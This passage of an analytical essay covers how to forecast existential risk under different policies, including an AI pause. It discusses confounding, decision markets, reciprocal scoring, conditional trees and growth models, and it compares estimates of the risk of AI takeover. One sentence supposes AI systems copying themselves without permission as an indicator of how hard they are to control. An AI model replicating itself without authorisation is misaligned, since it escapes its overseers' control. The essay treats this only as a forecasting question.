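without a pause: (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.95) / 0.65 = 81%

Both forecasts are correct, but a government that took the difference to be the effect of a pause would conclude that pausing lowers the chance of survival by seven points. Imposing a pause wouldn't change how hard AI is to control, so half the worlds would still be hard:

pause imposed: 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.97 = 83.5%

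no pause: 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 72.5%

The pause really raises the chance of survival by 11 points.

The bias can also make a policy look better than it is. Suppose a pause has no effect on survival, which is 90% likely in well-governed worlds and 60% likely in badly governed ones. The two kinds of world are equally common, but half of the well-governed worlds pause and only a tenth of the badly governed ones do. The forecast chance of survival is then 85% with a pause and 71% without one.

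The difficulty of control is a confounder, meaning a factor that affects both the choice of policy and the outcome. A forecaster can correct for it by estimating survival under each policy separately for worlds where control is easy and worlds where it is hard, then averaging the estimates, weighted by how common each kind of world is overall. To correct for every confounder this way, she has to know what they all are, and a real forecast may have dozens.

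She also has to say what imposing the policy involves. The table assumes that a pause would work just as well in worlds that would never have chosen it. If governments that saw no danger enforced it carelessly, the interventional figure would be lower than 83.5%.

The same problem arises in ordinary policy. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) imagine asking forecasters to predict American COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives might still predict more deaths with a mandate, because a severe epidemic would make governments more likely to order one.

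### Decision markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and the price is an estimate of the event's probability. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 using such markets to advise decision-makers, and he later called government by this method futarchy.

The economist's slides in *Conditional Markets* show how this might work for a decision about moving troops. A trader can exchange a dollar for four contracts, one for each combination of war or peace with moving the troops or leaving them. Exactly one will pay out. Dividing the price of "war and troops move" by the combined price of both contracts in which the troops move gives the probability of war if they move. The same calculation with the other two contracts gives the probability of war if they stay, and the decision-maker compares the two probabilities.

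If contracts on survival could pay out, traders in the example above would price "survival and a pause" at about 26 cents and both pause contracts together at 35 cents, which implies a 74% chance of survival given a pause. The corresponding figure without a pause would be 81%. These prices would summarise the traders' knowledge perfectly, but someone who chose the policy with the higher figure would choose the wrong one.

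*Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this objection early on, using the example of a presidential election. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight compared conditional markets to observational studies, which can find a correlation between two things without showing that either causes the other. Dynomight's later post *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* explains that knowing A has a 90% chance when you observe B does not let you infer the chance of A if you do B.

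Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* describes a real market that Bolton Bailey ran to test one of Dynomight's examples. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. A day before trading closes, the organiser reveals which kind B is. After trading closes, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and cancels all bets on the other.

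Before the announcement, traders priced B far above A, although everyone knew that A was more likely to land heads. A buyer of B wins if B turns out to be the all-heads coin. If B turns out to be the all-tails coin, its price collapses, the organiser flips A and the buyer gets her money back. A contract on B is therefore worth almost $1.

In that version the prices had become accurate by the time trading closed. In a second version, the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30 each day, closing the market if it is 1 and revealing which kind of coin B is if it is 2, so the decision may come before the information. Until one of these happens, B's price should be about 74 cents, so if the market closes first, the organiser will flip the worse coin. The mistake can be larger than one percentage point. Even if B had only a 45% chance of being the all-heads coin, its price would be about 62 cents,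 still higher than A's.

### Repairs and what they cost

Hanson accepts that these prices are misleading, but replies that the bias arises only when the decision depends on information that comes out after traders set prices. If the prices already reflect everything the decision-maker knows, the choice of policy can't reveal anything more about the world.

Hanson's simplest fix is therefore to hold the market just before the decision and let people with inside information trade. If the date of the decision is uncertain, he would hold a new market before each possible date, with waiting as one of the options. In *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that serious distortions are rare.

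This could work well for a company deciding whether to sack its chief executive. A pause on AI is harder to assess this way, because several governments would have to agree to it, they might negotiate for years, and they would probably react to any accidents in the meantime. Some of their most important information would also be secret, and officials who traded on it might reveal it.

Another repair is to make some decisions at random. Hanson once suggested rolling two dice and, if both showed a one, tossing a coin to choose the policy. Only bets conditional on this random choice would guide the decision. Since the coin toss doesn't depend on whether AI is hard to control, paused and unpaused worlds would be equally dangerous to begin with. In our example, this would impose the worse policy one time in 72, lowering the chance of survival by an average of 0.15 points. But the bets would be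 void in 35 cases out of 36, which gives traders little reason to do careful research.

Hanson more recently proposed rejecting at random about 5% of the changes that the system would otherwise have accepted. He thinks occasionally missing a good change does much less harm than making a bad one. In our example, the market would then have to count only the random rejections. Suppose governments adopt pauses as in the table, but reject 5% of them at random. If the market counts every future without a pause, it still puts the chance of survival without one at about 80%. If it counts only the random rejections, it puts that chance at 56%, compared with 74% with a pause, and correctly shows that a pause helps in the worlds where governments want one.

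Even accurate traders may have a reason to mislead. Suppose a government will choose whichever of two policies a market rates more likely to succeed, and will cancel all bets on the other. The market gives policy A an 80% chance of success and policy B a 30% chance. One trader knows that A's figure is right but that B's should be 60%. If she corrects only B's price, the government still chooses A and she earns nothing. If she also pushes A's price down to 50%, the government chooses B, cancels her false bets on A and pays her for improving the forecast for B. According to *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), Othman and Sandholm proved that some decision markets can be manipulated this way, with a fully informed trader gaining by getting the worse option chosen.

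*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) describes a solution by Chen and colleagues. The decision-maker commits to giving every option some chance of being chosen, and divides each forecaster's score by the chance that the chosen option had. A score for an option with a 1% chance is therefore multiplied by a hundred if that option is chosen. On average, a forecaster's score from each option is then the same however she influences the decision, so she has no reason to lie. For existential risk, this means sometimes choosing a policy that everyone believes is more likely to end civilisation.

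### Why bets on extinction can't pay out

None of these repairs helps if nobody will be alive to settle the bets. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives to 2100 pays in every future where anyone can collect. A trader who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and one who puts it at 50% therefore have nearly the same reason to buy it, and neither has a reason to buy a contract that pays if humanity goes extinct by then.

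Even if traders could collect after extinction, the long wait would discourage them from correcting small errors in the price. At 3% interest a year, a dollar payable in 74 years is worth about 11 cents today, so a trader could usually make more money elsewhere. Someone who expects early extinction could instead take money now and promise to repay more if the world survives. But this is an unsecured loan, so its terms would depend on whether the lender trusts her as well as on what they both think about extinction.

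Existential catastrophes that leave survivors are no easier to bet on. A permanent dictatorship might not honour bets against its own rise, and people might take decades to agree that a collapse was permanent.

### Paying people to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for dates after 2030, is meant to avoid this problem. The organisers recruit people with good forecasting records, divide them into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close their answer is to the other group's median. They can make these payments within days.

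The 2021 paper explains the incentive with a formula. Let α be how much a forecaster cares about the truth for its own sake and π how much the prize matters to her. Her best answer is a weighted average:

answer = (α × her own estimate + π × what she expects others to say) / (α + π)

If she expects the others to be careful and unbiased, her own estimate is her best prediction of their answers, so she should report it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as the one everyone can coordinate on, provided they all expect the others to aim for it. But if she believes the risk of extinction is 10%, expects the others to say 2%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she should answer 4%.

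Agreement on a careless answer can also be stable. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, who win only if they all give the same answer. They could all say zero without doing any work, or all say 100 million after a quick search, and none would gain by changing their answer alone. If the others know that at least one forecaster always does the research, they have a reason to do it too, provided they expect careful research to lead everyone to the same conclusion. That expectation is doubtful for existential risk, because experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about extinction after months of argument.

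The method also doesn't reward private information. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language has an incentive to ignore it if she thinks the other group hasn't seen it. The proposed remedy is to use large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it.

In the first of the paper's two studies, 1,284 members of the public predicted things like the weather, share prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. The researchers offered some of them prizes for matching what happened and others prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. On the main measure of accuracy, people trying to match the superforecasters did as well as people trying to match reality, and both did better than the control group. On a second measure, which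 used the whole range of outcomes people thought possible, those trying to match the superforecasters did slightly worse than those trying to match reality.

This supports the idea that people will work hard to match a respected panel. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that it isn't quite a test of reciprocal scoring, because the participants predicted a separate expert panel rather than each other.

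In the second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted American COVID-19 deaths under 13 policies in the summer of 2020. The organisers told them to assume that each policy took effect immediately across the country with everything else unchanged. With this wording, the organisers were asking for an interventional probability, because forecasters no longer had to consider what would lead a government to adopt the policy.

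| Forecast for 2020, both teams combined | Median |
|---|---|
| Deaths with no sudden change of policy | 280,000 |
| Lives saved by a federal mask mandate | about 30,000 |
| Lives saved by a mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order | more than 40,000 |
| Lives saved by a $20 billion vaccine prize | close to none |

The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. This agreement is encouraging, but the prize rewarded it, and both teams could read the same published studies. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the small benefit from banning only large gatherings. It gave weaker support to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy.

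The United States reported almost 379,000 deaths in 2020, so the baseline was too low by about 99,000. That error is more than twice the largest benefit the forecasters expected from any policy. The ranking could still be right if the same error affected every forecast, but nobody can check this directly because the country never adopted the 13 alternatives. In a survey afterwards, seven of 19 participants said they had not always reported their exact beliefs.

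The estimated benefit of a policy also depends on the baseline. A forecast that assumes no sudden change of policy still includes some chance that governments will adopt the policy later. In our AI example, the overall forecast is 78.6%, which includes the 35% of futures in which governments pause. The forecast for an imposed pause is 83.5%, so the benefit is 4.9 points measured against the overall forecast, but 11 points measured against no pause. Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest asking for forecasts with the policy, without it, and with no sudden change of policy.

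In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues proposed using reciprocal scoring to rank ways of reducing existential risk. This method could produce the right kind of estimate but couldn't show that it was accurate.

### Conditional trees

Forecasters can also look for earlier events that would change their minds. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They asked each person for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their estimate of that risk. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events that shows how much each would raise or lower the final probability.

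The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions and asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how they would react to it. They then ranked the questions by value of information, which depends on both answers.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 5% and is considering an event with a 10% chance of happening. If it happens, she will raise her estimate to 23%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 3%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two estimates must average to her present one, and they do, since 0.1 × 23% + 0.9 × 3% = 5%. Learning whether the event happens will move her estimate by 3.6 points on average. An event that would raise her estimate to 90% but has a one in a thousand chance would move it by 0.17 points on average, so it is much less useful to ask about.

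By the researchers' own measure, the most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. Its answer would resolve about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. The second most informative was whether AI systems would, by 2030, deprive many people of something important, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's voters from taking part in a national election. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting sites.

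The sample was small, and people may not react to an event as they said they expected to. The 2030 questions will resolve soon enough to check this, unlike a forecast for 2100. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a question series on a public forecasting site, lets anyone estimate the risk of extinction together with four of the most informative indicators.

A good indicator isn't necessarily a good target for policy. McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the links in their trees to be causal, so an event in a tree may help predict an outcome without causing it. For example, if AI systems start copying themselves without permission, that is evidence about how hard they are to control. But a law that stopped companies from reporting such incidents would make the indicator look better without reducing the danger.

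When the event in the tree is itself a policy, the forecast again combines the policy's effect with what its adoption implies about the level of danger. In our example, hearing that governments had adopted a pause should lower a forecaster's estimate of survival from 78.6% to 74%, even though the pause itself helps. A question about restrictions on computing power was among those the superforecasters found least informative. This may be because the protective effect of restrictions and the bad news implied by their adoption partly cancel out, but the question would also rank low if the superforecasters thought restrictions made little difference.

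### One person's estimates under several policies

Few people have published separate risk estimates for several policies. Ord did so early on, estimating the risk both with and without the response he expects from humanity. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, covers AI in more detail, with five plans that depend on how much political will there is to reduce the danger.

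| Plan | Who acts | What the plan assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, with strong international cooperation | About ten years for safety work and slow, controlled progress |
| B | The US government | A lead of one to three years, used for safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | A lead of two to nine months, spent on safety |
| D | A small team inside a company | Little support and limited computing power |
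| E | Almost nobody | No serious effort, so the priority is to create political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. One person made all these estimates using the same views about AI, so disagreements between forecasters can't explain the difference.

The 68-point gap may differ from the effect of imposing Plan A on a world heading for Plan E. A world with enough political will for Plan A probably also has more capable governments and more cautious companies, which would reduce the risk under any plan. It may also have had more frightening accidents, which would suggest AI is harder to control. These effects work in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the two risk figures which is larger. The estimates also cover only AI takeover, so they leave out the other dangers civilisation would face during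 a ten-year delay.

The plan with the lowest risk may not be the best one to work towards. The abstract of Greenblatt's article recommends concentrating on Plans C and D, which need less political will. If the risk estimates for Plans A and E are accurate, a campaign that shifted one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the overall risk by 0.68 points. A campaign that shifted four points from Plan E to a plan only 20 points safer would lower it by 0.8 points.

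Plans with the same letter can be different policies. The AI Futures Project published a set of plans in 2026, and its *AI 2040* presents Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives some of the terms, including checks on large data centres and ways to destroy newly built computing power if the deal breaks down. According to TheZvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the project's Plan B involves sabotaging China's AI programme to gain time, whereas Greenblatt describes his Plan B as a lead secured by the US government. Anyone comparing risk estimates for "Plan B" would need to check which plan each estimate refers to.

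The set also includes a complete shutdown, Plan S, which the project doesn't recommend because it expects such an agreement to be unstable. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that Plan A would work as written. He thinks it might still produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he believes has a better chance. A survival estimate for Plan A therefore depends on whether the forecaster assumes governments stick to it or can change course when they learn more.

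## Does faster technological progress raise or lower the total risk?

Greenblatt's estimates of the risk from AI fall as developers get more time for safety work. Many people would apply the same reasoning to technology in general and conclude that slower progress is safer. Deutsch thinks faster progress is safer, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner have built a model in which it usually is. The disagreement is largely about how each year's risk depends on the speed of progress.

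### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than caution. People can't return a ball to the urn, because they can't un-invent a technology.

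His main example is an imaginary version of nuclear weapons. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. In the imaginary version, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments couldn't keep the method secret for long, because other physicists would rediscover it, and they couldn't rid the world of glass, metal and batteries. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would still be about 8,000 people.

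The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what the law forbids, and the world has no reliable way to solve global problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake. People also have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

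Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from many such disasters, so the hypothesis could be true even if the risk of existential catastrophe were low. Bostrom considers the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

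A technology can be a black ball without giving everyone the means to cause mass destruction. If nuclear submarines had been easy to track, each superpower might have been able to destroy the other's weapons by striking first, and fear of such a strike could have driven either to attack. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, billions of people could have ruined the planet just by burning fuel. An experiment that everyone believed to be safe might also turn out to be catastrophic.

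Bostrom's general remedy combines extremely effective policing within states with strong global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while software watches for suspicious behaviour. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay defending rapid progress, objects that a global surveillance state would itself be an existential risk, because governments have committed many of the worst massacres in history. Bostrom says he is only identifying one reason in favour of such a system, not weighing its drawbacks.

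In the simplest version of the urn, drawing balls faster brings the danger forward but doesn't change the total risk, so the hypothesis doesn't imply that all research should slow down. Suppose that civilisation would reach lasting safety after 100 more inventions, and that each has an independent 0.4% chance of being a black ball. The chance of surviving all of them is 0.996¹⁰⁰, or 67%, whether they take 100 years or 200.

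### Deutsch's reply

Deutsch told Walker that this calculation is mistaken because every white ball reduces the number of black ones. For example, a way to make vaccines within days of an outbreak would turn many deadly pathogens into manageable ones, including some that nobody has created yet. He values fundamental science most because it can protect people from dangers they haven't foreseen. A few people may work on destroying civilisation, he says, but many more could work on countermeasures. He therefore thinks we should draw faster.

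*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* develops this idea with an urn that contains only a black ball and a white ball, which is the black ball's antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, they have a 50% chance of drawing the black ball first and perishing. If they draw both at once, they get the antidote along with the black ball and survive. The essay concludes that having more researchers work at the same time reduces the risk.

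This effect is small in a larger urn. Suppose there are 100 balls, including one black ball and one antidote, and people draw ten at a time. The chance of drawing these two together is 9/99, or about 9%. This raises the chance of survival only from 50% to about 55%.

Faster progress can help more if a dangerous invention doesn't destroy civilisation immediately and people have time to find an antidote. Bostrom says that many nuclear strategists see the mid-1960s as a turning point in the Cold War, because by then both superpowers could be fairly sure they could retaliate after an attack. Before that, each had more reason to strike first in a crisis. If all military research had gone twice as fast, this dangerous period might have lasted half as long.

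That conclusion holds only if people build and deploy protective technologies, and make any necessary agreements, as fast as they invent weapons. It also depends on the essay's assumptions that every dangerous technology has an antidote and that a civilisation that had discovered everything would be safe. Bostrom thinks there may be no technology that protects against nuclear weapons, and that destruction might keep its advantage over defence however advanced civilisation becomes.

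### Does the past favour speed?

Deutsch argues that past civilisations died from too little knowledge and never from too much, and he extends this argument to other human species. He told Walker that at least five of those species, all now extinct, could create explanatory knowledge. He infers this partly from their use of fire.

Adding these species doesn't make the sample more informative, because none of them could have built a nuclear weapon or engineered a virus either. Only our civilisation has had such knowledge, and for at most about 81 years.

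New knowledge has also helped destroy societies that didn't create it. Bostrom points out that European advances in ocean travel and weaponry were effectively a black ball for indigenous peoples in the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. He thinks the superior technology of *Homo sapiens* probably contributed to the extinction of the Neanderthals. As Deutsch says, more knowledge might have saved the victims, but faster progress everywhere would also have given their attackers better weapons.

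A deeper problem is that any catastrophe can be blamed on "too little knowledge". If an engineered virus killed everyone in 2060, it would be true that humanity had lacked the right vaccine. If the first atomic test had ignited the atmosphere, it would be true that the physicists had lacked a better theory of nuclear reactions. But both catastrophes would also have resulted from people learning how to do something dangerous. Deutsch himself holds that a good explanation must be hard to vary while still explaining the facts, and this one can be made to fit any facts.

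Even if past civilisations fell because they lacked knowledge, as Deutsch claims, it doesn't follow that we should speed up technological progress. In 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that its designers expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they hadn't realised that one form of lithium in the bomb would add to the explosion. They lacked knowledge, but they needed to study lithium more before the test, and holding the test sooner wouldn't have helped. Deutsch's claim could be tested against history if it said that protective knowledge usually arrives before it is needed when all research speeds up equally. The fall of ancient civilisations is weak evidence on whether this is true.

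Past hazards also differ from new ones in whether knowledge can make them worse. Learning to irrigate fields didn't make droughts more severe. But Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, argues that a deep enough understanding of nature can always be used for both good and harm. For example, researchers who design viruses for gene therapy need to control how those viruses spread and evade the immune system, and knowing how to do this could also help someone make a deadlier virus.

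Having more defenders than attackers may not be enough either. Suppose 1,000 groups each attempt an attack that could end civilisation, and defenders have a 99.9% chance of stopping each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of stopping them all is only 37%. Deutsch's argument works much better for dangers that a single discovery can eliminate, such as a disease with a perfect vaccine.

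The modern West is a more relevant example than ancient civilisations. In *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), Deutsch told the podcaster Sam Harris that the West's institutions have kept it stable through hundreds of years of rapid change. He attributes this to a tradition of criticism that lets people correct mistakes, and says that all earlier attempts to establish such traditions failed. The West's stability is evidence that a society can change quickly without collapsing, but for most of that period people couldn't have destroyed civilisation even if their institutions had failed.

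Harris also asked why we see no sign of advanced aliens, and whether this might mean that gathering knowledge is eventually fatal. Deutsch answered that we know too little about how aliens would behave, and that humans might be the first civilisation in the galaxy. He thinks it very implausible that civilisations generally destroy themselves, and more plausible that most settle into a comfortable routine and stop progressing. The lack of visible aliens could fit any of these possibilities, so it can't show whether progress is dangerous.

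### Getting through a dangerous period sooner

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue for faster technological progress without relying on ancient history. In their simplest model, all risk is state risk, meaning that the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A, which rises without limit. Some levels are more dangerous than others because their mix of weapons and defences differs.

Civilisation passes through each level once, and the time it spends there is inversely proportional to the speed of progress. Cumulative risk, X, can therefore be added up over levels of technology instead of years:

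X = ∫ δ(A) / speed(A) dA

Doubling the speed of progress through some range of technology levels A halves the risk from that range. If total risk is finite, this raises the chance of long-run survival. If total risk is infinite, the chance of surviving forever is already zero, so a temporary acceleration can't lower it, and a permanent acceleration might make total risk finite.

Faster progress can raise the hazard at first and still be safer overall, because it brings forward the period when the hazard is low. Stopping progress would keep that period from arriving. If technology stays forever at a level where the hazard is 0.1% a year, civilisation has an even chance of perishing within 693 years and will almost certainly perish eventually. Going backwards may not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might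 be lower, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and biological dangers of the following century again.

The result depends on speeding up everything that affects the hazard by the same proportion. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it fails. The hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, (1 + t)⁻², which reduces the hazard over time regardless of how fast technology grows. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of long-run survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero, because technology advances faster while safety improves at the same rate as before.

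### Richer people buy more safety

The simplest model also gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can sacrifice some consumption to make the world safer, by banning risky products or paying for things like pandemic detection. Let x be the share of potential consumption that people keep, so that x = 0.9 means they give up a tenth of it for safety. Actual consumption is A × x, and the hazard is

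δ = c × A^α × x^β

where c is a constant. The exponent α measures how much more dangerous the world becomes as technology advances if people keep the same share. The exponent β measures how much safety they get by keeping a smaller share.

Survival first requires β to be greater than α, so that the hazard would fall if people held their consumption constant and spent all further economic growth on safety. If β were smaller, people would have to shrink their consumption towards zero to stay safe.

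People must also want to buy enough safety. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. If γ is 1.5, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner take as a central estimate from economics, doubling everyone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth only about a third as much. When γ is greater than 1, consumption can improve life only up to a limit. Rich people then gain little from consuming more but would still lose everything in a catastrophe, so they choose ever more safety.

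Under the planner's best policy, long-run survival is possible only if γ is greater than 1. The hazard then eventually falls exponentially, which keeps cumulative risk finite. If γ is 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to keep cumulative risk finite. If γ is less than 1, the hazard levels off above zero.

The hazard can therefore rise while people are relatively poor and fall once they are rich. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have found a similar pattern in models of pollution. The pattern doesn't require the planner to care much about future generations. Expecting faster growth also makes the planner more careful before it arrives, because a better future is more worth protecting.

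Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with α = 1, β = 2, γ = 1.5 and 2% growth a year, starting in 1949. They set the present hazard at 0.1% a year, and it starts to fall around 2049. The chance of long-run survival from now on is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, but it would lower the chance of surviving the first ten years after the leap from 98.9% to 98.7%, because the more dangerous years would come sooner. Someone who cares mainly about the next decade could therefore oppose an acceleration that improves civilisation's long-run chances.

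These figures illustrate the model, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the inputs partly to make the curve easy to see. In the simulation, people make no sacrifices until about 2049. After that, the share of potential consumption they keep eventually falls by about 1.2% a year, so within two centuries they would be giving up roughly nine-tenths or more of what they could consume. They would still be several times richer than when the sacrifices began, but no government has ever asked for anything similar.

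Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020. They think this greatly understates the real effort, because it leaves out both the consumption people forgo under regulation and the safety measures they pay for partly for other reasons. But they also cite an argument by Shulman and Thornley that present policy is far from optimal, and they accept that bad policy can weaken or reverse their result. They say slower progress would be safer in this kind of model only if the policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growing rich sooner.

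Growth can also be too slow. If technology grew only as a power of time, t^k, rather than exponentially, survival would require k to be greater than 5 under the chosen parameter values. A civilisation whose technology grew as t⁴ would keep getting richer and safer forever, but too slowly to avoid an eventual catastrophe.

In the model, growth reduces risk largely because it makes people willing to regulate dangerous technologies strictly. The model therefore offers little support for combining rapid progress with permanently light regulation.

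### When the danger comes from change itself

The case for speed weakens if the main danger is transition risk, which comes from the move to a new technology rather than from the time spent exposed to existing hazards. Faster progress can shorten that exposure, but it doesn't reduce the number of dangerous transitions. It also leaves less time to prepare for each one, just as running across a minefield leaves less time to look before each step.

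Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this by making the hazard proportional to speedⁿ, where speed is the rate at which technology advances and n is the exponent they call ζ. Without any safety policy, the total risk from passing through a given range of technology is proportional to speedⁿ⁻¹. Faster progress therefore lowers the total if n is less than 1 and raises it if n is greater than 1. If n is exactly 1, each invention carries the same risk however quickly the next one follows, as in the simplest urn, so only refusing to go further can reduce the total. The economist Charles Jones assumes this in a model he compares to Russian roulette.

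A good safety policy makes speed look better again. If people are already sacrificing consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk in the model whenever

n < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the limit is 5. But the limit is only 1 until people start making sacrifices, which happens in about 2049 in the simulation described above.

The higher limit also relies on a generous assumption about safety measures. It assumes that the same sacrifice can protect people from two experiments at once, so running them together requires less sacrifice than running them one after the other. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that this is reasonable for monitoring sewage for new diseases, which protects against outbreaks from every laboratory in the area, but not for safety equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself. They say the model probably exaggerates this advantage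 of speed, and that other plausible models might not favour faster progress.

The conditions for long-run survival are different in each version of the model.

| Source of risk | When long-run survival is possible | Effect of faster progress on total risk |
|---|---|---|
| State risk, no policy | The hazard falls towards zero fast enough | Lowers it if it is finite |
| State risk, best policy | β > α and γ > 1 | Lowers it |
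| Transition risk, no policy | Progress stops, or the risks of later inventions add up to a finite total | Lowers it if n < 1, raises it if n > 1 |
| Transition risk, best policy, steady growth | β > α + n and γ > 1 | Depends on n, β and γ, and on whether safety spending has begun |

### A worked illustration

A simplified case shows how much depends on n. Suppose civilisation has to pass through a dangerous stretch of technological development that lasts 200 years at normal speed, and that it will be safe afterwards. Let s be the speed of progress, with s = 1 for normal speed, and let the hazard be 0.2% × sⁿ a year. The stretch lasts 200/s years, so the cumulative risk is

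(200/s) × 0.002 × sⁿ = 0.4 × sⁿ⁻¹

All these numbers are invented. The table gives the chance of surviving the whole stretch.

| | Half speed (400 years) | Normal speed (200 years) | Double speed (100 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 0 | 45% | 67% | 82% |
| n = 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| n = 2 | 82% | 67% | 45% |

Suppose the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of technological progress raised to the power n. Doubling the speed halves the time in danger, so the effect on cumulative risk depends on n. If n is 0, the yearly hazard stays the same and the cumulative risk halves. If n is 1, the hazard doubles and the cumulative risk is unchanged. If n is 2, the hazard quadruples and the cumulative risk doubles.

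The comparison also depends on the date we choose. If n is 1, speed doesn't affect the chance of getting through the whole dangerous stretch, but doubling it lowers the chance of surviving the next 100 years from 82% to 67%, because the faster civilisation goes through the whole stretch in that time and the slower one only half of it. Someone comparing S(policy, date) at 100 years would therefore prefer normal speed, but at 200 years the two speeds give the same chance of survival.

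The real hazard is probably a mixture. Suppose half of it comes from existing weapons (n = 0) and half from hasty development (n = 2) at normal speed. The hazard is then 0.1% + 0.1% × s² a year, and the cumulative risk is 0.2/s + 0.2 × s. This is lowest at normal speed, where the chance of survival is 67%. Either doubling or halving the speed would reduce that chance to 61%. So the safest speed may lie between a standstill and full speed, and evidence that stagnation is dangerous isn't enough to justify accelerating.

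The choice of speed still matters when n is uncertain. If n is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the chance of survival at double speed is the average of 82% and 45%, or 63%. The chance at half speed is also 63%, and both are lower than the 67% at normal speed.

### What evidence bears on n?

The exponent n seems to depend on the type of danger. The risk that a president mistakes a false alarm for a nuclear attack doesn't depend much on how many scientific papers people publish that year, so n is close to 0. For a physics experiment that the laws of nature make either safe or fatal, n is about 1 if people check it just as carefully at any speed of progress. When haste makes each invention more dangerous, n is greater than 1.

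Suppose, for illustration, that the risk from each new technology is inversely proportional to the safety work people do on it. The value of n then depends on how much safety work increases as progress speeds up. If people introduce twice as many technologies a year and do twice as much safety work, each technology gets the same attention as before, so the yearly hazard doubles and n is 1. If they introduce twice as many but the total safety work stays the same, each technology gets half as much and is twice as risky, so the yearly hazard quadruples and n is 2. To keep the hazard unchanged (n = 0), they would have to do four times as much safety work.

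So even if safety work keeps pace with progress, speeding up doesn't reduce the total risk from new inventions in this example. Speeding up reduces that risk only if safety work increases by a larger factor than the pace of progress, or if the new inventions remove enough dangers, as Deutsch expects.

Nielsen's examples suggest that safety keeps up best when companies quickly suffer from their mistakes. Deaths per airline passenger have fallen roughly 50-fold in the last 50 years. Passengers notice crashes, so manufacturers and airlines have strong reasons to prevent them. Safety lagged far behind for asbestos and cigarettes, which take decades to harm people, and for pollution, which mostly harms people other than the buyer.

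Protection can be expensive even against a very old technology such as fire. As of 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including safer materials and detection systems. Building codes require much of this spending, and governments take time to write and enforce such rules. Nielsen argues that defences against new threats can often develop only as fast as institutions act, while discovery can move much faster. If AI sped up science tenfold without speeding up governments, n for many dangers could be well above 1.

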